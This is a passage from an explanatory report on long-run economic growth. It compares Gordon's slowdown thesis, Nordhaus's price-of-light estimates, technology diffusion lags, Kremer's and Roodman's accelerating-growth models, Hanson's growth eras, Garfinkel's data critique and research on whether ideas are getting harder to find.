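Gordon looks at the whole house instead of a single room. His article is an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), which argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed American life in a way that cannot happen again. In 1870, working-class families carried water in from outside and heated it over a fire, and some people bathed once a month. By 1940, 94% of urban homes had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets, 73% cooked or heated with gas, 58% had central heating and 56% had a refrigerator. The number of registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 26.8 million in 1930, or about nine for every ten households. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 in 1870 to 72 in 1970.

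A country can make most of these changes only once. Gordon argues that since 1970, rapid progress has been confined to entertainment, communications and information technology. Food became more varied, cars became safer and more convenient, and air travel became less comfortable.

Gordon uses Hurricane Sandy to illustrate how much the older inventions matter. In 2012 the storm cut off power to parts of New York and New Jersey, leaving people without lifts, light, heating or running water. But computers and phones need electricity too, so the example doesn't show whether the old inventions matter more than the new ones. Gordon notes that people also lost contact with one another once their batteries ran out.

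In his productivity figures, American output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.7% from 1970 to the mid-2010s. This rise and fall fits neither a constant growth rate nor a steadily rising one.

Although growth in output per hour slowed after 1970, the average yearly gain was the largest so far in absolute terms. If output per hour in 1870 is set to 100, these rates bring it to 244 in 1920 and 971 in 1970, so the second half-century added 727. At the slower rate after 1970, Americans needed only 33 years to add another 727.

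Total factor productivity, which Gordon considers the best guide to technological progress, does not support the weak version in the same way. He reports that it has grown since 1970 at barely a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. It is only one part of the growth in output per hour, alongside better education and more capital per worker. But even if it had accounted for the entire 2.8% a year, it would have risen from 100 to 398 between 1920 and 1970, an increment of 298, and at a third of that rate the next fifty years would add only 235. With any lower starting rate, the later increment would be an even smaller fraction of the earlier one. By this measure, American technology has advanced since 1970 in smaller steps as well as at a slower rate.

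Gordon places his "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, but productivity grew fastest after 1920. To explain the delay, he favours the work of the economic historian Paul David, who counted almost four decades between the opening of Edison's first power station in Manhattan in 1882 and the surge in productivity when factories electrified. Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. It grew roughly twice as fast between 1996 and 2004 as in the previous quarter-century, but that surge lasted only eight years, while the one from electricity lasted for decades. A count of inventions can therefore place the greatest change a generation before most people felt it.

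In *Is Growth Over?*, Krugman (2012) agreed with Gordon that electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water had brought the most dramatic of the industrial revolutions. But he had come to think Gordon's pessimism about the future of technology was wrong, because computers that drew on huge databases were starting to do things, such as recognising speech, that only people could do a few years earlier.

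### The price of light

Figures like Gordon's depend on price indices, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index doesn't fully account for improvements in quality, measured growth is too low. Nordhaus (1996) tested this in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* using light, because a lumen is the same whether it comes from a wood fire or a fluorescent tube.

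He estimated what a given amount of light had cost since Babylonian times. The Tampa Bay Times turns his results into the light that 60 hours of work would buy, measured in hours from a modern bulb:

| Time and source | Light for 60 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Prehistory, wood fire | about 1 hour |
| Babylonia, about 1750 BC, oil lamp | 88 minutes |
| Revolutionary America, tallow candle | 10 hours |
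| 1990s, electric lamp | more than 50 years |

Between Babylonian times and the American Revolution, the amount of light an hour's work bought grew by about 0.05% a year, doubling roughly every 1,300 years. From then until the 1990s it grew by about 5% a year, doubling every 14 years. Kerosene came early in this second period. According to NPR's *The History of Light* (2019), it raised the amount of light a day's labour bought to about five hours, from ten minutes in Babylonian times. The price of light therefore supports the strong version over the long run, though most of the acceleration may have come from a single change of pace. In a passage of the same broadcast carried by WFDD, Nordhaus describes modest improvements until around 1800 and then an enormous change.

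Conventional price indices missed most of this. They follow the prices of products such as candles or electricity, and they can miss the gain when people switch to a product that gives more light for the money. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travellers who choose to pay twice as much to fly. An index that records only the doubled cost of the journey leaves out what they got for the extra money. Nordhaus found that traditional indices overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, an error of nearly 4% a year over about 190 years.

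This makes it likely that living standards have risen faster than the statistics show, but it does not by itself overturn the slowdown Gordon describes. If the indices miss the same amount of growth every year, true growth is higher in every period and the slowdown remains. To erase it, they would have to miss about 1.1 percentage points more per year after 1970 than they did between 1920 and 1970. Light provides no evidence of that, because electric lighting had largely finished spreading through American homes before 1970, and the indices undercounted that gain too. Light is also an extreme case. Nordhaus chose it much as Krugman chose the kitchen, though he had a good reason, since light is easy to measure.

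Light also shows that a large increase can leave daily life almost unchanged. When 60 hours of work bought 88 minutes of light, a household that could afford twice as much gained light it badly needed. Once the same work buys 50 years of light, another doubling adds far more light than the earlier one did, but hardly anyone would notice it.

### How long inventions take to arrive

An invention changes nobody's life until people use it. Times Higher Education's *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance* reviews a book by the historian David Edgerton, who wants historians to study the technologies people used instead of the newest ones. Airlines, for example, turned down supersonic aircraft in the 1970s because they preferred economy to speed.

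People in different places also start using a technology at very different times. Half of American households had a refrigerator by 1938, according to figures from McArdle in The Dish's *The Evolution Of The Modern Kitchen* (2013). According to the source she cites, Britain reached that point 30 years later, though she finds that hard to believe. If it is right, the refrigerator reached most British kitchens after 1957, and Krugman's test might have had a different result in Britain.

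In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn measured such delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added recent digital and energy technologies and found an average delay of 41 years.

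The delays used to be much longer. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) reports average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, and 110 years for powered ships, which date from 1788. Part of the decline could be because newer technologies have had less time to spread, since one invented in 1980 cannot yet have taken a century to arrive anywhere. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries caught up with one another three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

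Shorter delays between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country can make life there change faster, even if invention does not speed up. Suppose one major invention appears every ten years, and the delay shrinks steadily from 100 years for an invention of 1800 to 50 years for one of 1900. The inventions of that century then arrive between 1900 and 1950, one every five years. That is twice the rate at which they were invented, but it lasts only while the delay keeps shrinking. Once the delay settles at 50 years, new technologies again arrive once a decade.

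A technology can reach a country decades before most people there notice any difference. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, separately measures when 25 technologies reached 139 countries and how intensively people there went on to use them. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, but the gap in use widened, and the paper attributes the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century to the gap in use. The study for the World Intellectual Property Organization found that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced ones do.

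## How progress can raise its own growth rate

The growth rate can rise with the level (B above 0) only if a larger economy has some advantage in growing that a smaller one lacks. For most of history, that advantage may have been a larger population. More people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people.

The loop depends on ideas being what economists call *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Roodman borrows an illustration from Thomas Jefferson, who compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another. A village that doubles in size needs twice as many ploughs, but somebody has to invent the plough only once. An invention therefore takes the same effort however many people use it, while the number of possible inventors grows with the population.

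A small example shows how this can turn steady growth into accelerating growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital and skills, makes one unit of output in a generation, and adds as many units of each input as it makes of output. If technology never improves, inputs and output both double every generation, and output goes 1, 2, 4, 8. Roodman works through the case in which technology grows by the same rule as the other inputs. In the first generation, technology and the other inputs all double, so output quadruples to 4. In the next, each rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. One more generation would take it to 1,764, a 49-fold increase.

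The last link in the loop, from output to people, rests on the theory of the English economist Thomas Malthus. According to *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), the theory holds that better technology before the industrial era raised incomes only temporarily, and eventually left a larger but not significantly richer population. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) describes a broadly consistent history, in which living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and the population grew enormously.

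### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993) turned these steps into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^a, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population, and *a* is a number below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person therefore falls as the population grows. Kremer assumes that the population keeps growing until output per person falls back to subsistence. If *a* is two-thirds, a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 33% more people at the same income as before.

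He also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. Doubling the population therefore doubles technology's growth rate. Because population follows technology, the population's growth rate also doubles when the population doubles. This is the report's equation with B = 1.

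The model applies to groups of people who share ideas, so it does not predict that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people.

### Testing the model on a million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. He found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The table compares his fitted line with the growth rates in his data.

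| Start of period | World population | Yearly growth on Kremer's line | Yearly growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.63 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.45 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The line fits well between 1500 and 1900 but badly for 1000 BCE, when the population grew about six times as fast as the line implies. It accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but mainly because recent high growth rates dominate the calculation. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%. He also estimated the exponent, B, from the data and got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the weights and on whether he stopped in 1960 or 1980.

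A rising growth rate does not prove that a larger population caused it, because each advance in technology might make the next one easier whatever the size of the population. Kremer calculated that for this effect alone to match the population record, every doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

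He then looked at regions that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and finally Tasmania, where people lacked even some of the tools used on the Australian mainland. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of that order would be 1 in 24.

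The test is clever, but it covers only four regions. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so size could have helped for reasons unrelated to the number of inventors. The model predicts the order of the regions better than their population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of his estimate of the actual density.

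### Why the curve reaches infinity

When B is above 0, the solution of dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) has a simple form if we follow y^(−B) instead of *y*. This quantity gets smaller as *y* gets larger, and would be zero only if *y* were infinite. Its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Substituting the equation for dy/dt cancels every *y* and leaves −B·s, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year:

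y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t

Here y₀ is the level at the start and *t* is the number of years since then. A positive quantity that falls by the same amount every year must reach zero, and it does so after y₀^(−B)/(B·s) years. The starting growth rate is s·y₀^B, so the time left is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 2% growth, the formula gives the same 50 years as before if B is 1, 91 years if B is 0.55, and 500 years if B is 0.1. If B is 0, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity, and the formula would divide by zero.

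### Roodman's estimate for gross world product

Roodman applied the equation to gross world product instead of population, because he thinks output is a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. He also let each random shock change the level from which all later growth starts, whereas Kremer in effect added a separate random error to each period's growth. In Roodman's simulations, runs of good or bad luck can bring an economic takeoff by 3000 BCE or delay it beyond 5000 CE.

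His preferred estimate of B since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next four take 68, 47, 32 and 22. Those five doublings multiply output by 32 in about 269 years. Ten doublings take 309 years, and infinitely many would take about 315. That last total becomes 294 years if B is one standard error higher, or 341 if it is one standard error lower.

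Roodman's estimate of B stayed well above 0 when he changed the data. Cutting the earliest figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, lowered it to 0.49. Raising them in the same pattern gave 0.62, and using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade gave 0.43. But the first two checks cover only cases where the early figures are all too high or all too low. If some were too high and others too low, the errors could create or hide an acceleration between two dates, and these checks don't test for that.

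When Roodman's fitted model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which it reaches infinity is 2047. On a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in that year, the last doubling before 2019 would have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. With the growth rate of 2000 to 2019, the formula above gives about 50 years left instead of 28. Recent growth has therefore been much slower than the long-run pattern implies.

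Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted. Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, then compared actual output with the range the model predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of that range, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1960, output has been low in the predicted range. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. A smooth curve therefore describes the overall direction of growth better than its timing.

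Roodman does not expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources to a simulated economy and lets production use them up, the takeoff turns into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests. He also considers the economic theory behind steady growth weaker than it looks. Robert Solow's standard growth model reaches a constant growth rate because Solow assumed technology improves at a constant rate. When Roodman lets output affect technology and every other input, constant growth almost never occurs.

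### Hanson's separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In a revised version, Hanson (2000) estimated that world output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate is constant within each era (B = 0), so the overall acceleration comes from the changes between eras.

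Hanson's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years implies growth of 11.6% a year, about three times as fast as gross world product grew between 2000 and 2019. The world economy has not grown at that rate in any period. In his model, it is still moving from the farming rate towards the industrial one. Slow recent growth is therefore a problem for his account as well as Roodman's.

The two accounts differ on what makes growth speed up. On Roodman's curve, size itself is enough, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are irregularities in a continuous rise. In Hanson's account, an economy can grow a hundredfold at the same rate, and growth speeds up only when a new way of producing things takes over. The new method may have existed for a long time before it mattered. If 1% of an economy doubles every ten years while the rest stands still, the fast part at first adds less than a tenth of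 a percentage point to total annual growth. Forty years later, it makes up 14% of the economy and adds about one percentage point. A graph of the total can therefore show a fairly sudden break even though neither part's growth rate has changed.

A single model can produce both long stagnation and a sudden takeoff, so a takeoff does not prove that history consists of separate eras. Jones's 1999 model generates a long stagnation followed by a dramatic rise in consumption. Roodman simulated an economy with four inputs that nearly stagnates for centuries before output explodes around 1800. When he lowered the starting stock of everything except population by about 0.3%, the same economy decayed and never took off.

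### Garfinkel's case against steady acceleration

Good data could help distinguish between these accounts, but Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data are mostly too poor to show steady acceleration before modern times. He examined the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

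The best-known studies also share much of their data. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population series with income estimates by the economist Angus Maddison to build a history of world output, which Hanson then used. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), background research for the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Maddison's own population figures before 1500 draw heavily on the same atlas. Roodman uses both the atlas and Maddison's data, and quotes McEvedy and Jones's joking admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Because the studies share these sources, their agreement about the distant past is not independent confirmation.

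Whether population growth sped up after the year 1 can depend on the estimate for that year, which is uncertain. In the atlas figures, world population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, when it stood at 170 million, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. Kremer also reprints estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose midpoint for the year 1 is 300 million. With Durand's figures for the year 1 and 1500, growth slowed from 0.043% a year before the year 1 to 0.035% after it.

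Garfinkel also collected archaeological estimates of population, including some based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. He found that the more reliable series were, if anything, slightly at odds with proportional acceleration. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but argues that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming. He also thinks Kremer exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before the modern era.

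The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes one of the main arguments against continuous acceleration, which is that growth in that period looks too slow to fit it. The data after 1500 are better, and in them the growth rate rose over several centuries, which three constant rates describe poorly. Christiano also objected to choosing a different break for each archaeological series. Random fluctuations in smoothly accelerating growth often look like two separate periods, so anyone free to choose the break can get a good fit.

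Kremer's figures support Christiano's view of the later period. Population growth rose from 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.45% in the late eighteenth, 0.8% around 1900 and 1.8% in the 1950s. This acceleration was gradual relative to a human lifetime, but a single transition lasting several centuries could produce the same numbers.

### Roodman's replies

Roodman first replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel's evidence counts mostly against Kremer's value of 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to size, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 already rejects that value. The important question for the future is whether B is above 0, since any positive value makes growth accelerate without limit. This reply answers part of the criticism, but bad data make it harder to establish any value of B, including a small positive one.

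His second point was that any curve can be said to fit any series if the errors are left unexplained. To compare two models, researchers must state how the errors arise in each, then check whether the errors behave that way. Kremer and Roodman both did this, whereas Hanson and Garfinkel mostly did not. The standard is fair, but Roodman's model does not fully meet it either, since its errors come in runs (three high readings in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then low ones since 1960). He accepted that growth may well speed up in episodes.

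Roodman argued that the future would be no calmer if growth came in episodes. By Hanson's doubling times, output grew about 250 times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, and about 140 times faster again in the industrial era. Hanson suggested that another era might begin within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. Two earlier transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third, let alone its speed, but also weak evidence for ruling one out. On a smooth curve, forecasters should already see growth speeding up as the economy gets larger, whereas if growth comes in eras, output could rise steadily for decades and give very little indication of the next one.

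Garfinkel's criticism is convincing for the period before 1500, because changing a single disputed population figure can make the acceleration disappear. The case for B above 0 therefore rests on the rise in growth after 1500 and on the contrast between very slow ancient growth and fast modern growth. Both are real, but neither can show that growth sped up continuously in between.

### When productivity growth began in England

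England's unusually long records of wages and prices allow a closer look at the centuries when productivity growth began. Wages alone are misleading, because the Black Death raised them by making workers scarce, without any improvement in technology. *When Did Growth Begin?*, by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, separates the effect of labour scarcity from that of productivity between 1250 and 1870. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of a few per cent per decade, and a faster rate from about 1810.

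The flat period before 1600 fits Kremer's model poorly. His fitted line implies population growth of about 0.2% a year when the world's population is roughly 400 million. If land's share is one-third, technology should then have improved by about 0.07% a year, or by more than a quarter between 1250 and 1600. England might have missed that improvement, since it was a small country and ideas travelled slowly. But its record shows no sign that growth rose gradually to its later rate.

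These estimates look most like a transition with at least two stages, which is close to Garfinkel's view. They also do not fit a single sudden jump around 1800, because growth had begun two centuries earlier. Estimates for one country cannot settle what happened to the whole world, though, and any loop between people and ideas would have worked across all the places that traded knowledge.

### New ideas from old ones

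Progress can also raise its own growth rate without any increase in population if inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The economist Martin Weitzman explored this possibility in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190 and 40 can form 780, so each doubling of the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs produced a useful new idea each year, the number of new ideas per year would also roughly quadruple whenever the stock doubled. This corresponds to B = 1 in the report's equation, even with a constant population.

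Some inventions clearly arise this way. Roodman quotes an example from the economist Paul Romer. A century before Romer wrote, people could use iron oxide for visual stimulation only as a pigment, but later they could put it on plastic tape to make video recordings. The gain came from combining an old material with knowledge about plastics, magnetism and electronics.

The twentieth century gives a reason to doubt that combination alone sets the pace of progress. Kremer notes that income per person grew by 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% by its end. If technology could accelerate by itself, its growth rate should have kept rising faster and faster through the twentieth century, but it did not. Weitzman's own explanation is that people have to test each combination, and most are useless. Once there are more combinations than people can test, progress depends on how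 many researchers and laboratories a society can afford. More combinations can then give researchers more to try, but they do not by themselves raise the growth rate.

### Why the loop broke around 1960

The population growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Famine and war had interrupted the loop before, but this time people chose to have fewer children as they got richer.

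Kremer's fuller model predicts such a break. In his simple version, population adjusts immediately to any improvement in technology, so income per person doesn't rise. But population can grow only so fast. As a larger population speeds up technological progress, output begins to grow faster than population can, and income per person rises. At low incomes, extra income keeps more children alive. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable, women's wages rise and families spend more on educating each child, so births fall. The income growth that the loop produces therefore eventually breaks it, even without famine or environmental collapse.

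Output can keep growing after that, but its growth no longer automatically produces more inventors. The pace of technological progress then depends on how much existing technology helps people invent more. Kremer considers a version, proposed by Charles Jones, in which additions to technology get larger as its level rises, but less than proportionally. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate then gradually falls, and it can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Kremer chose numbers to match both ancient and modern history, with technology growing by 2% a year and population by 1% in the leading economies. With those numbers, halving population growth would eventually halve the growth of technology to 1%, and a constant population would eventually bring it close to zero.

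This would explain why growth in rich countries looked exponential for so long, since population growth would have kept it going. But the American record fits poorly. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, according to Roodman, while output per person kept growing at much the same rate. One reason may be that Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world, where the population was growing faster for much of that time. Countries can also move more of their people into research, which can hide the effect of slower population growth for decades.

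Several changes could raise the growth rate again without restoring the loop. Training more of the world's population as researchers would help, but only until everyone suited to the work was doing it. Paying parents to have more children might work in the long run, but Kremer points out that it could slow technological progress at first if larger families leave people poorer and therefore individually less likely to invent anything. In either case, the extra inventors would have to come from government action or a change in customs, because higher output would not produce them by itself. For growth with B above 0 to return, getting richer would have to lead an economy to produce more of something that helps make inventions. This happened with people until the 1960s and might happen with AI that can carry out research.

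## Why each further advance can cost more

How fast technology improves depends on how many people do research and how much each of them adds. Economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas:

growth rate of A = θ·S^λ·A^(φ−1)

*A* is the level of technology, usually measured by total factor productivity. *S* is research effort, for example the number of full-time researchers, and θ (theta) is a positive constant that sets the overall pace.

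The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add to the growth rate at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, perhaps because two teams make the same discovery. At λ = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is constant at φ = 1, because *A* drops out of the equation. When φ is between 0 and 1, as in the version that Kremer took from Charles Jones, the increments grow but the growth rate falls. At 0, the increment is the same every year, and below 0 the increments shrink, as if researchers had made the easiest discoveries first. With the number of researchers fixed, this is the earlier equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B = φ − 1.

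If technology grows at a rate *g* and φ is below 1, the term A^(φ−1) falls by about (1−φ)·g a year. To keep the growth rate constant, S^λ must rise just as fast, so the number of researchers has to grow by (1−φ)·g/λ a year. The table applies this to technology that starts out growing at 1% a year, with λ = 1.

| φ | Growth in researchers needed to keep technology growing at 1% | Years for technology to double if the number of researchers stays constant | Growth rate after that doubling |
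|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 69 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% a year | 74 | 0.87% |
| 0 | 1% a year | 100 | 0.5% |
| −1.5 | 2.5% a year | 186 | 0.18% |

### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, stays constant. In the equation above, with λ = 1, it does so only if φ = 1. The paper found that research productivity falls sharply almost everywhere, and that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same growth rate.

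"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" mostly measures effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. This also allows for differences in talent, because if laboratories hire less able people as they expand, those people earn less and so count for less. The main results below come from the 2017 working-paper version and the 2019 online appendix, except the range for cancer and heart disease, which comes from the published article as cited by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*.

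| Case | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | growth of total factor productivity | spending on research, software, books, music and films | 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | growth in transistors per chip | research spending by chip firms and their suppliers | 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | growth in yield per acre | spending on breeding and crop protection | about 5% a year |
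| New drugs, 1970–2014 | number of new drugs approved in the US | research spending by drug companies | 5-fold |
| Cancer and heart disease | years of life saved | number of scientific papers on the disease | 1.2-fold to 25-fold |

Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a little under half, so most of the 41-fold fall in growth per unit of effort comes from the rise in effort. For chips, Bloom and colleagues treated growth as a steady 35% a year, so the entire fall comes from an 18-fold rise in effort.

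The results vary with the details. Research productivity for chips fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which research spending is counted. For new drugs, it had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered. In the appendix's checks with other wage measures, one of the two measures for cotton shows research productivity rising by more than 2% a year. The overall direction is more certain. Even if λ were 0.5, which Bloom and colleagues consider extreme, an 18-fold rise in chip researchers would still count as a rise of more than fourfold.

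Nintil asks whether the chip result is mainly due to Intel. If so, some companies may have become worse at research. For Intel alone, research productivity fell by a factor of 347. But Intel was young in 1971 and had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its spending was bound to rise much faster than the industry's. The figure for all firms avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the industry became less efficient or the work became harder.

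Research productivity falls whether it is measured across the whole economy or product by product. The economy-wide measure can wrongly suggest a fall if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, because each product may have only as many researchers as before. Studies of single products avoid this mistake but miss growth from entirely new products, such as the move from steam to electricity. Neither problem alone can explain the fall in both measures, though a mixture of the two is harder to rule out.

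Another objection, raised by Alston and Pardey (2022) in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, is that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by that year's research effort, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years and also wears out. A fixed delay between research and its effects would matter little. If effort grows by 4.3% a year, as in the American data, then effort 20 years ago was always about 43% of the current figure, and research productivity falls at the same rate whichever figure is used. The wearing out of knowledge is a more serious problem. Some crop research only stops pests and diseases from reducing yields, so yields can stand still while researchers do useful work.

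### How fast ideas get harder

Research productivity for chips fell quickly partly because chips improved so quickly. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the last, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. For the whole economy, the appendix's alternative estimates imply that research productivity falls by about 2.5% whenever technology improves by 1%, so each doubling of technology cuts research productivity by a factor of nearly six, and φ is about −1.5. Chips are therefore near the top of the earlier table and the economy is at the bottom, although research productivity fell at similar yearly rates in both.

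This also helps answer the main objection from Guzey and colleagues, that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the yearly increase in transistors grew more than a million-fold while the number of researchers grew only 18-fold. Both calculations describe the same history. Each researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971 but a smaller percentage, which is what a φ of 0.8 would produce.

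Guzey and colleagues are right that the definition of steady progress changes from case to case. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved, so equal increments qualify as steady progress, but in agriculture they use percentage growth, even though crop yields rose in roughly a straight line. But using increments for crops would not remove the decline in research productivity. Yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so the switch would change the result by a factor of two at most, whereas a fall of 5% a year over 40 years is nearly eightfold.

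### Crawford's reply

In *Exponential growth is the baseline*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this explains a slowdown. In the 1860s, doctors could reduce deaths from infection by washing their hands, but now they need to sequence genomes. He argues that growing output has always required growing inputs. A start-up hires more people as its sales rise, and nobody worries that its percentage growth per employee is falling.

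Crawford also borrows a calculation from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. If American growth since 1930 had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the economy would now grow by 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million. This is a good argument against expecting φ to be 1, but it does not show how far below 1 φ is, which determines how many more researchers growth will require.

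Crawford argues that reinvestment can offset the decline in research productivity, because an economy that spends a constant share of its output on research will spend more each year as it grows. But researchers' wages rise too. Suppose a country spends 3% of its output on research, and output per person doubles. Research spending doubles, but so does the cost of hiring each researcher, so the country can afford only as many researchers as before. In the model used by Bloom and colleagues, too, a constant share of output pays for a constant share of the workforce. Reinvestment can therefore buy more of the equipment that gets cheaper relative to wages, but the number of researchers still depends on population.

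He recognises this in the second half of his essay, where he worries that population growth is ending. Moving more people into research can only delay the problem. If 1% of a country's workers were researchers and their number doubled every 13 years while the workforce stayed constant, every worker would be a researcher after 86 years. The Center for Global Development expects that less discrimination and a greater focus on innovation could prolong rapid progress, but that growth in living standards will probably slow eventually.

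Both sides therefore agree that steady growth has needed ever more researchers. Bloom and colleagues treat this as evidence against models in which a fixed number of researchers can keep growth constant, while Crawford sees it as normal in a growing economy and says it was already true when growth was fastest, in the early twentieth century. The figures for the whole economy begin only in the 1930s, too late to test that last claim.

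### Philippon's equal increments

Bloom and colleagues and Crawford both take a constant growth rate as the standard. The economist Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by equal increments and never grew at a constant rate. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since gained about 0.0245 a year, with no sign of the increment shrinking. On this view, the slowdown that Gordon dates from 1970 appears only because equal increments are a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

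If the level starts at 1 and rises by 0.025 a year (a rounded figure), growth starts at 2.5% a year. After 40 years the level is 2, and the same increment is 1.25% growth. After 60 years the level is 2.5 and growth is 1%.

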